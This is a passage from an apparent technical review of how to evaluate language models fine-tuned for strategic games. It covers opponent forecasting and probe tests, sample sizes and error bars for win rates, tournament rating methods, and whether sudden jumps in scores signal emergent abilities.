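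## Does the model track its opponent or follow a fixed pattern?

A model can beat unfamiliar opponents without predicting what they will do. For example, it could beat most of the simple rock-paper-scissors bots by remembering which moves had worked before. To find out whether a model is forecasting its opponent's moves, researchers have to test the steps that lead up to the model's move as well as the result of that move.

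### From the history to the move

Xie and colleagues divide each round of hide-and-seek into four steps. The model reads the record of earlier rounds, forecasts the probability *q* that the opponent will pick the first action, works out the best reply to that forecast, and acts. If *q* is above one half, the seeker should pick the first action and the hider the second.

A player can choose well with a poor forecast, because the best choice depends only on whether the forecast is above or below one half. If *q* is really 0.6, a seeker who forecasts 0.95 and one who forecasts 0.61 will both pick the first action and earn the same on average.

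| Step | How to test it apart from winning |
|---|---|
| Read the history | Look for information about the opponent in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt |
| Forecast the opponent | Ask for forecasts on recorded matches and compare them with the true probabilities |
| Choose the best reply | Supply the correct information about the opponent, then supply information from another match |
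| Act | Check whether the move is the best reply to the model's own forecast |

Recorded matches make the comparison fair because every model sees the same history. In live play, a model's moves affect what the opponent does next, so two models soon face different situations.

Researchers use the information from another match, which they call shuffled, as a control because extra text in a prompt might help just by drawing the model's attention to the opponent. If shuffled information helps as much as the correct information, the model isn't using the information's content.

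### Better play with poor forecasts

The opponents in hide-and-seek are programs, so researchers can look up the true value of *q* in every round. They score each forecast by its squared error. If *q* is 0.6, a forecast of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12, and a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01. Always forecasting 0.5 requires no knowledge of the opponent, so it is a useful baseline.

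The table gives the average squared error for Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. The first used imitation training that had improved the model's play against ToM2 in both roles. In the second, the model trained on the forecasts, and the prompt described the opponent's type and settings.

| Training | Error before | Error after | Always answering one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good moves | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.052 |
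| Forecasts, with the opponent's type given | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.059 |

After imitation training, the model's forecasts were still much worse than a constant guess. They were typically off by about 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for always answering 50%.

Overconfidence could explain some of this, because Xie and colleagues took the forecast from the model's confidence in answering 0 or 1. But within a match, the forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose, so making the model less confident wouldn't fix them. The test covered only 60 forecasts from six matches, and Xie and colleagues can't fully verify that they tested the saved version whose play had improved.

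The model may have played better because it had become less predictable. The version trained only on moves did about as well against ToM2 as it would have by tossing a coin, which doesn't require predicting the opponent's moves.

Training directly on forecasts worked much better. After the model trained on 240 ten-round matches, its forecasts on 60 new matches were typically off by about 10 points. Another version also had to report the opponent's internal state, and its error was 0.098, worse than before training. Invalid answers, each counted as an error of 1, explain part of this, but the error was 0.070 even without them.

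Good forecasts don't guarantee good play, and Xie and colleagues haven't yet tested these forecasting models in live matches. They did test an earlier model this way, one that had learned to predict the opponent's actual moves. When a rule outside the model turned its forecasts into actions, its average score against ToM3, ToM4 and ToM5 rose from −9.4 to +0.3 points per match, a large improvement but only to the level of a coin toss.

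### Using information and finding it

The forecasting model had learned to forecast opponents when the prompt described what kind of opponent it faced. On a fresh set of matches, removing that description raised its error from 0.012 to 0.052.

Xie and colleagues then trained two copies of the model further. The first copy's training examples always included the description, and the second's included it only half the time. When both forecast from the history alone, the first had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034. So training on some examples without the description helped, and it didn't noticeably hurt forecasts when the description was present. But forecasts improved only for ToM1 and ToM2, and got worse for ToM0, the simplest of the three. For ToM2, the model still wasn't clearly better than a constant guess. Each copy came from a single training run.

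GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules for updating its estimates, its forecast was within 0.001 of the truth in 52 of 54 cases, so it could clearly do the calculation. On a separate set of 24 matches, where it had neither the rules nor the opponent's identity, its error was 0.064. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind had an error of 0.019 using the same histories. The predictor had the advantage of that training, but its lower error shows that the histories contained useful information that GPT-5.4 missed.

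The next experiment gave GPT-5.4 one piece of that information, the opponent's belief about how likely GPT-5.4 was to pick the first action. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of this belief, and in 52 when it was given the true belief. With shuffled beliefs, its choices earned about 0.11 points less per round than with its own estimates. GPT-5.4 must therefore have been using the content of the beliefs it received.

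But the true belief makes the decision easy. If a hider expects the seeker to pick the first action, the hider will probably pick the second, so the seeker should too. GPT-5.4 could work this out in one step without understanding how the hider formed its belief.

A model can also react to information without benefiting from it. In one Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, replacing true beliefs with shuffled ones changed about 10% of its moves but made no clear difference to its forecast accuracy. Someone who counted only the changed moves would have concluded that the model was using the beliefs.

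### Opponents that disclose their strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues used a similar test for their generated card games. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Five models then played against these programs with a full description of the opponent's strategy added to the rulebook. Three of the five also played the same deals without the description.

Models gained an average of 0.72 chips per game from seeing the strategy, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 chips, the only statistically significant gain for a single model.

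For five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models and a third frontier model came very close to the best response when they could read the opponent's strategy. This is good evidence that they can work out how to exploit an opponent once they understand it. Llama's identical scores suggest that it couldn't use the description, but its intervals are wide. Over all 20 games, it gained 0.45 chips when the strategy was disclosed, which may be chance.

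The scores for hidden strategies are much weaker evidence about whether a model tracks its opponent. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had almost nothing to learn from. A score of 0.81 probably reflects sound play in general. The scale also sets 0 at the worst possible response, so even random play would usually score above 0.

Repeated deals against the same hidden program would be a better test. If a model started at 0.81 and climbed towards 1 as it saw more of the program's moves, it would be learning how to exploit that opponent. Comparing the climb before and after game training would show whether training had improved this ability.

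### Looking inside the model

A model's activations may also contain information about its opponent that doesn't appear in its output. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses probes to test this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Probes are simple statistical models that researchers train to predict something, such as an opponent's card, from the language model's activations, without changing the language model.

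The experiments used three kinds of game. The first was a repeated two-action game with random payoffs, against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The second was a larger version of Kuhn Poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which four players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know, then vote on who that player is.

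The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the model chose its move, and asked the model the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on four of the five things tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answers were more accurate on the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activations.

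A probe might compute an answer itself instead of finding one that the model has already computed. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the raw payoffs and moves in the prompt. This predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model's activations must have contained more than a copy of the prompt. But it predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. That strategy is how often the opponent picks each action, which can be estimated by counting the opponent's moves.

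The models' information about their opponent also became less reliable when they had to combine several steps. In one test, the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt gave each type's probabilities, probes on the two larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different probabilities in red and blue rounds, and it was sometimes close to chance when the model had to work out each type's strategy from a payoff table.

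The models also updated their estimates less accurately as matches went on. Suppose one type of opponent picks action A 28% of the time and the other picks it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent picks A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. A model that reacts less and less to new evidence may miss a change in its opponent's behaviour.

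### From beliefs to moves

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* also calculates how much a model could have earned by acting on its information about the opponent. For 1,000 of the two-action games, the researchers found the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy. This reply earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

The 95% figure includes small gains as well as large ones. For example, a model that gives the right action a 90% probability would still earn slightly more by always choosing it. The size of the gain is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34% of the gap between the payoff from random choice and the best possible payoff, while acting on the probe's estimate would have covered more than 97%.

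This shows that Llama made poor use of helpful information, but that information was mostly a count of the opponent's past moves. The result is better evidence that Llama made poor decisions than that it had a hidden understanding of its opponent.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when choosing its move. To test for this, the researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had identified, as if the model expected a different opponent, and checked whether its choices shifted towards those it made when facing such an opponent. In the two-action games, they did in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. The information seems to influence the models' moves, but only weakly.

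Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but it didn't consistently improve their payoffs. GPT-5.4 benefited from supplied beliefs in hide-and-seek, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models. The results for GPT-5.4 mini partly support this. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

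The models sometimes played well without identifying the opponent. In the test with two opponent types, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time and Qwen3 86% when they could see the payoffs. These results came from the version where probes were worst at finding the opponent's type. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves, which wouldn't require knowing its type.

### Does the written reasoning drive the move?

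When a model writes out its forecast and best reply before moving, the steps may look like the chain Xie and colleagues describe, but the text may not determine the move. In one of their checks on Qwen2.5-7B before training, the final move in all 2,000 decisions matched the reply the model had called best. That reply was correct for the model's own forecast in 96% of decisions as hider, but only 39% as seeker. The model usually named the opposite of the action it expected from the opponent, which is correct only for a hider.

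Training can make a model's written reasoning steps consistent without making them accurate. After one run of reinforcement learning that rewarded both accurate forecasts and consistent answers, the model's steps agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecast error was 0.117, worse than the 0.078 from always answering one half, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was predicting its opponent and responding correctly to each prediction.

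Shadarevian and colleagues examined whether reasoning about the opponent was associated with better results. A language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for how much it considered the opponent, the player's private information, and later stages of the game. More reasoning about private information was associated with larger gains in games where that information mattered most, and the same was true of planning ahead. They found no such association for reasoning about the opponent.

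Thinking about the opponent may still be useful. The models had only one deal in which to learn about each opponent, so they had little to gain from it. The study also observed the reasoning without changing it, so it can't show that the private-information reasoning or the planning caused the better results.

### Good play that doesn't need a forecast

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, such as tossing a coin in hide-and-seek, doesn't have to track the opponent. GPT-6 Astra played close to equilibrium in the generated card games. In the ones that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, 99.1% of its decisions lost nothing against an equilibrium opponent. Such strong play isn't evidence that the model understood any particular opponent.

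A model that fails a forecasting test may still have strategic capability, because it may have learned a safe policy, which is a strategic skill. The test matters when someone claims that training taught the model to adapt to other players or to understand what they are thinking.

Xie and colleagues suggest testing that claim with opponents that look alike to a model using a simple habit but require different replies from one that tracks beliefs. Suppose two opponents have each picked the first action in 60% of rounds. One picks it at random with that probability, while the other picks whichever action it expects the model not to pick. A model that only counts moves would treat both opponents the same way, but one that tracks beliefs would change its move when the second opponent's expectation changed.

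## How large must the margin over the base model be?

Every comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base model uses a limited number of games. If the fine-tuned model wins 55 games out of 100 and the base model wins 50, another 200 games could easily reverse the order. The margin counts as evidence only if it is larger than luck would usually produce. Luck affects the games themselves, the choice of opponents and the training run.

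### The noise in a win rate

Suppose a model wins each game with probability *p* and the games are independent. Its win rate over *n* games will typically miss *p* by about one standard error, which is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model wins half of 100 games, the standard error of its win rate is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so it covers roughly 40% to 60%.

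The difference between two models is noisier than either win rate, because both are uncertain. Its standard error is

√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / *n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / *n*<sub>2</sub>)

With 100 games per model and win rates of 50% and 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point margin.

Researchers can work out beforehand how many games they need. They usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so each model needs

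*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, games per model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of planning for language model tests in general.

The table shows how quickly the number changes with the margin. It also gives each margin in Elo points, calculated as 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the higher win rate.

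| True win rates | Difference in Elo | Games needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 7 | 39,200 |
| 50% and 55% | 35 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | 70 | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 147 | 90 |

A test with too few games can also exaggerate the gains it detects. With 100 games per model, only a margin of about 14 points or more counts as significant. If the true gain is 5 points, the test will detect it about one time in ten, and in those cases the reported gain will average about 17 points.

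### Draws and low ceilings

Counting a draw as half a win reduces the variance of game results. If *m* is the average score and *d* is the share of draws, the variance per game is *m*(1 − *m*) − *d*/4. If 60% of games are draws, the number of games needed to detect a rise from 50% to 55% falls from 1,560 to about 620 per model. The ordinary win-rate formula, *m*(1 − *m*), omits the draw term and so overstates the uncertainty.

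Draws can also hide an improvement. No player can beat a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, so a model's win rate against one is 0% before and after training. If each draw counts as half a win, a model that used to lose 60% of these games and now loses 20% has raised its score from 20% to 40%. The score can't rise much further, because even a perfect player would get only 50%.

Mammadli and colleagues found a similar ceiling in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. The ten models they tested all tended to spread the budget evenly, and their average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100. Once models come close to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, none can gain much over the others, so playing more games won't separate them. Testing them against an opponent with exploitable habits might,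 and so might measuring each model's exploitability directly.

### Getting more information from each game

In many games, one seat has an advantage over the other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing tournament for language models run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. In one of its games, Dark Hex, players build a path across a board without seeing each other's stones. The player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex. Each model should therefore play both seats equally often.

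In games with random deals, replaying the same deal with the seats swapped also reduces noise, because a strong hand that helps the model in one game helps its opponent in the next. When Plomecka and colleagues treated each such pair of games as one unit, the intervals became about 12% narrower for a bargaining game and 10% narrower for poker. Narrowing them that much by playing more games would take roughly a quarter more games.

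The base model and the fine-tuned model should also play the same deals against the same opponent. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, pairing them multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, about 780 shared deals would give the same precision as 1,560 separate deals per model. The correlation may be much lower in long games, where different early moves soon lead the two models into different positions. If the results are only wins or losses, researchers can use the same exact test as for problems that only one of two models solved.

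Poker results are so noisy that researchers have developed a stronger method. *AIVAT* (2016) shows how to remove much of the luck from each result without favouring either player, using a rough estimate of how many chips each position is worth. Whenever a card is dealt, the method takes the estimated value of the new position, subtracts the average over all the cards that could have come, and deducts the difference from the result. Suppose a model wins 40 chips, but the last card raised the value of its position to 30 when the average card would have left it at 10. The method deducts 20 chips for luck, leaving the model with 20. If the card was unlucky, the method adds chips instead.

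These corrections average out to zero over many hands, so poor value estimates don't bias the result, though they remove less of the noise. AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the actions of any player whose strategy the evaluators know. It can also average over all the hands this player might have held, because the other players can't see those cards and would have acted the same way.

*AIVAT* reports that its variance-reduction method cut the standard deviation to a third, so that a test needed about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found nearly the same reduction, 68%, over a million hands that a small poker program played against itself. *PokerSkill* (2026) applied the method to language models playing no-limit hold'em and estimates that its 5,000 hands were as informative as 150,000 hands scored without it.

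The 1,000-hand match between GPT-4 and the PokerBench model had a standard error of about 30 big blinds per hundred hands, which would fall to about 10 if cut to a third. The reduction may be smaller for a language model, though, because correcting for luck in its own actions requires knowing how likely it was to take each one. If evaluators get those probabilities wrong, they may subtract skill along with luck.

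### Games that share a deal, an opponent or a set of rules

The sample-size formula assumes independent games, but 1,500 games might consist of 15 opening positions played 100 times each. If a model understands one of those openings badly, it will tend to lose all 100 of those games for the same reason. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With *m* games per cluster and a correlation of ρ between games in the same cluster, *n* games carry about as much information as

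*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,500 games are worth about 138. Researchers can allow for this by computing one average per opening and basing the interval on how much those averages vary.

Plomecka and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in their own system. In two of their games, two copies of one model team up against two copies of another. The program that schedules matches counted each team game as four results, one for every pair of opposing players, although it had only one outcome. In simulations of one of these games, this overcounting raised the share of supposedly settled pairs of models that were ranked in the wrong order from 0.26% to 1.68%.

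Opponents form clusters too, because training may help against some and not others. Mammadli and colleagues adapt a formula from Miller for this case. If models A and B each play *K* games against the same *M* opponents, the smallest true gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.80 × √((ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / *M*)

Here σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of each model's results against a single opponent, and ω² is how much the gap between the models varies from one opponent to another.

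Suppose the gap in win rate between the model and its base model has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across opponents, and both models win about half their games. With 8 opponents and 100 games against each, the smallest gap the test can detect is about 12 points. Unlimited games against those 8 opponents would only lower that to 10 points. Playing 32 opponents 25 times each takes the same 800 games per model and lowers the detectable gap to 8.6 points.

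Mammadli and colleagues found the same limit when they played each pair of models 300 times per game. The share of differences they could detect stopped rising at around 150 runs, and in some games the test detected none even with all 300. The number of runs needed to reproduce the order of two models in the full data 95% of the time ranged from 20 in Cournot Duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce, to 200 in Colonel Blotto, so no single number of runs suits every game.

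Whether to include ω² depends on the claim. The variation between opponents doesn't matter if a team claims only that its model improved against eight named opponents. If the team claims that the model improved against opponents in general, those eight are a sample, and the interval has to account for the variation between them. The same applies to rule sets, because thousands of deals in one card game are still a sample of one game.

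### Variation between training runs

More games also can't show whether training would work as well with another training seed. If runs vary with a standard deviation of τ, and researchers test *S* trained models on *n* independent games each, the variance of the average win rate is about

τ²/*S* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*Sn*)

Playing more games reduces only the second part.

The first part was large for the three reward-trained models of Nie and colleagues, which solved 58%, 40% and 14% of the payoff tables with five actions per player (37% on average), compared with 2% for the base model. Each model was tested on 50 tables. Pooling the results as 56 successes out of 150, which gives an interval of about ±8 points, would be appropriate only if all three models had the same true success rate.

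To estimate what the training procedure achieves on average, each run should count as one observation. The standard deviation of the three results is 22.1 points, so the standard error of their average is 22.1 / √3, or 12.8. Three runs give an unreliable estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval uses the *t*-distribution's multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is 37% ± 55 points, which runs from below zero to 92% and includes the base model's 2%.

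Nie and colleagues later tested on 150 tables and averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If that test also covered three training runs, the interval is still about ±45 points, even with three times as many tables. Their imitation-trained models were much more consistent, averaging 61% with a standard deviation of 9 points. Their interval is about 39% to 83%, far above the base model.

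Reward training can produce a better model despite the wide interval, since a model that solves 29 of 50 tables is clearly better at this test than one that solves a single table. All three trained models also scored higher than the base model, but if training were equally likely to help or hurt, that would still happen one time in eight. The interval calculation also assumes that results from different runs follow a bell curve. Three values are too few to check this, and a success rate can't be below zero.

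Three runs can therefore support the claim that a particular trained model improved or reveal that a procedure is unstable, but they can't give a useful estimate of the average gain when results vary this much. Six runs with the same average and spread would give an interval of about ±23 points, from 14% to 60%, which excludes 2%. According to Nie and colleagues, each run took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, so three more would have been feasible. For a large model, a single run may use the whole budget, in which case the developers should limit their claim to the model they trained.

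### Choosing the best result

Suppose a team compares its model with the base model in five games against four opponents. That makes 20 comparisons. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, each would still have a 5% chance of looking significant, and the chance of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%

A team that reports only its best comparison will therefore find an apparent improvement more often than not. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team may sincerely decide that poker is the best test of strategy after seeing the model improve at it. Selecting the strongest of several checkpoints or playing more games until the margin becomes significant has the same effect.

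The simplest remedy is to choose the main comparison before the test. The plan should list the opponents, the games, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the result that would count as success. The team can still report other results, but as ideas for later tests.

If an unexpected result looks interesting, the team can repeat that comparison with new deals and new opponents, and count only the new games. The new opponents matter because the team may have picked a model that happens to suit the old ones.

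A team that wants to draw conclusions from all 20 comparisons can correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so each result needs a *p*-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the tests share games or opponents. It also makes real gains harder to find, since detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 2,970 games per model instead of 1,560. The Holm correction gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It applies the 0.25% threshold to the smallest *p*-value, 5%/19 to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold.

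Researchers can also make the interval account for the selection of the best checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which ranks models by having other models judge their answers, resamples its match results 200 times and selects the best checkpoint again each time. The interval then reflects some of the luck in that selection. However, the paper warns that the selection still used the evaluation data and that the intervals leave out variation between training seeds.

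### Detectable and important margins

With about 39,000 games per model, a team could reliably detect a rise in win rate from 50% to 51%, but few people would call that a new strategic capability. A gain of 20 points could matter a lot even if a test with 20 games can't confirm it. The team should decide before testing what the smallest gain that matters is, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above it. If only gains of at least 10 points matter, an interval from 3 to 9 points shows that the model improved, but not by enough.

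A margin in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was to improve. It would help to report the share of the gap between the base model and a strong reference player that training closed:

(fine-tuned − base) / (reference − base)

The reference could be a solver or the best response to the test opponent. If a base model wins 50% of its games at a dice game and a perfect player would win 60%, a model that reaches 55% has closed half the gap. In a game that a perfect player always wins, the same 5 points would close only a tenth of the gap.

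The payoff tables are a real example, because a solver succeeds on all of them. On tables with five actions per player, using the best of four attempts, the imitation models closed (61 − 2) / (100 − 2), or 60%, of the gap between the base model and the solver. The reward-trained models closed 36% on average. With a single attempt, the figures are 33% and 21%.

This measure is unreliable when the base model is already close to the reference player, because the denominator is small and a little noise can change the share greatly. The share also depends on the scale. If the base model wins 50% of its games, the fine-tuned model 75% and the reference player 95%, training closed 56% of the gap in win rate but only 37% of the gap in Elo. Researchers should therefore choose the reference player and the scale in advance, and publish the three underlying scores and an interval around the share.

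### A tournament that keeps running

A model's margin can also go out of date because developers release new opponents and change the software that runs the games. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes the platform behind the DeepMind and Kaggle tournament, left a combined rating across games and a more efficient schedule to future work. Plomecka and colleagues added both in November 2026, with results covering 39 models, ten games and 147,015 matches.

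The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength γ and predicts that model *i* beats model *j* with probability γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>). Elo makes the same prediction when a model's rating is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(γ), but Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once instead of updating ratings after every match. A draw counts as half a win. Each of the ten games has equal total weight, so a game with more matches doesn't dominate the rating.

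The rating intervals come from a bootstrap. For each game and each pair of models in a given seat order, the program draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded matches, allowing repeats, and then recalculates every rating. After 500 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval, which is about 14 Elo points wide on average. The intervals separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking.

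To save matches, the scheduler estimates the confidence level for which model in each pair is better at a given game. A pair keeps its full quota of matches while this confidence is 95% or less. Above that, the quota shrinks, so a quota of 100 becomes 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. If later results lower the confidence, the scheduler can add matches again. The tournament needed 61.7% fewer matches than giving every pair its full quota. Most of the remaining matches went to close pairs, where extra matches are most useful.

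Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. Using 1,462 of those games on average, the scheduler put 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. Dividing the same number of games equally among the pairs put 97.9% in the same order. But the scheduler's ratings were no closer to the full tournament's, with a typical error of 36 Elo points against 34 for equal division.

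The scheduler decides which opponents a model meets most often, which can shift its rating. This matters when comparing a model with its base model, because the size of the gain is as important as its direction. In simulations that removed one model and then re-entered it, the top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings because they now played a larger share of their matches against close rivals. Giving the base model and the fine-tuned model identical schedules is a safer way to measure the effect of training. Each training run should also enter as a separate player, because the bootstrap intervals cover chance variation in the matches but not in the training.

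Small changes in test conditions can also shift ratings in the tournament. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models after updating the software that presents the games and reads the answers. Those models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 Elo points, while the ratings of the 15 models they left unchanged moved by at most 27. A rise of 101 points is equivalent to going from a 50% win rate to 64%. A team that tests its base model with the old software and its fine-tuned model with the new software could measure a gain of that size even if the fine-tuning had no effect.

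## Does a sudden jump in results mean that an ability has emerged?

A model's win rate may stay near zero for most of a training run and then climb to 80% within a few checkpoints. Steady improvement can produce this curve, depending on how researchers score the games and which opponent they use, so the jump doesn't show by itself that the model suddenly learned to think strategically. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, mostly over tasks other than games.

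### The claim and the reply

Wei and colleagues use "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, and collected tasks that show this pattern. One task tests whether a model understands a word in context. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, but Google's PaLM beat chance when scaled to 540 billion. Even the largest models of the time did no better than chance on some tasks, including chess.

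Wei and colleagues also noticed that the scores might miss some improvement. On six of the tasks, larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even at sizes where their scores stayed near chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains sudden jumps mainly by how tests are scored. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, an answer of *L* tokens is right with probability about *p<sup>L</sup>*. As *p* rises steadily, *p<sup>L</sup>* can stay close to zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

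"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether a jump can come from the way answers are scored. When arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family were scored by counting wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance, so the earlier tests had been too small to detect their few correct answers. The researchers also created a jump on purpose by giving image models credit only for reading a whole group of handwritten digits correctly. The models had improved steadily at reading the digits, but under this scoring they seemed to improve suddenly.

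Wei and colleagues argued that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on tasks that require only a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scores also have a threshold, since a model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most likely. When they instead scored models by the probability they gave the right option, the jumps disappeared for the LaMDA models they checked.

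Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the claimed abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often tests use those scores. The rescored answers are better evidence because only the scoring changed. The researchers do not claim that real jumps are impossible.

### Where the dispute stands

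*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level. This happened with continuous scores too, so harsh scoring can't explain those cases.

Luck in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of training seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The likelihood of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size.

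Suppose successful training runs score 80% and failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises in a straight line, from 20% to 35%, 50% and 65%. A team that trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% or 80%, and may conclude that the ability appears at the smallest size that happened to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of the model 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, one group of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. The two groups also differed on a continuous score. But the failed models hadn't relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer, so the split mainly reflected whether a model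 had relearned the answer format. Game training could produce a similar split if some runs learn to give valid moves and others don't.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during single training runs. They still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works.

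### Twenty correct moves in a row

Games can be even harsher than arithmetic tests, because one mistake may lose a long game. The table shows how often a player gets through a game where any mistake loses, assuming mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy per move | Average mistakes in 20 moves | Success over 5 moves | Success over 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 59% | 12% |
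| 95% | 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 95% | 82% |

Over 20 moves, raising per-move accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the success rate by 46 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 11. The same player improves much more evenly in the five-move game. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 80% accuracy, a test of 50 twenty-move games has a 56% chance of including no successes, making the ability look absent.

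Mistakes usually matter less in real games than the calculation assumes, because opponents don't punish every one. The calculation fits invalid moves better, so a late jump in win rate may come from slow progress at following the format.

### Jumps near the opponent's level

Win rates can also jump in games where no single move is decisive. The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and its predicted win rate follows an S-shaped curve as that difference changes. A gain of 100 rating points adds about 14 percentage points to the model's win rate if it starts level with its opponent, but only about 1 if it starts 800 rating points behind.

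Here is what a model that steadily gains 200 points per checkpoint would score against three opponents:

| Model's rating | Opponent rated 1000 | Opponent rated 1600 | Opponent rated 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1200 | 76% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1400 | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| 1600 | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 1800 | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| 2000 | 99.7% | 91% | 24% |
| 2200 | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

A team that tested only against the middle opponent would see the win rate rise from 9% to 76% in three checkpoints. Against the strongest opponent, the rise would come much later. We can't conclude from either jump that anything unusual happened to the model at that moment.

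### How to check a jump

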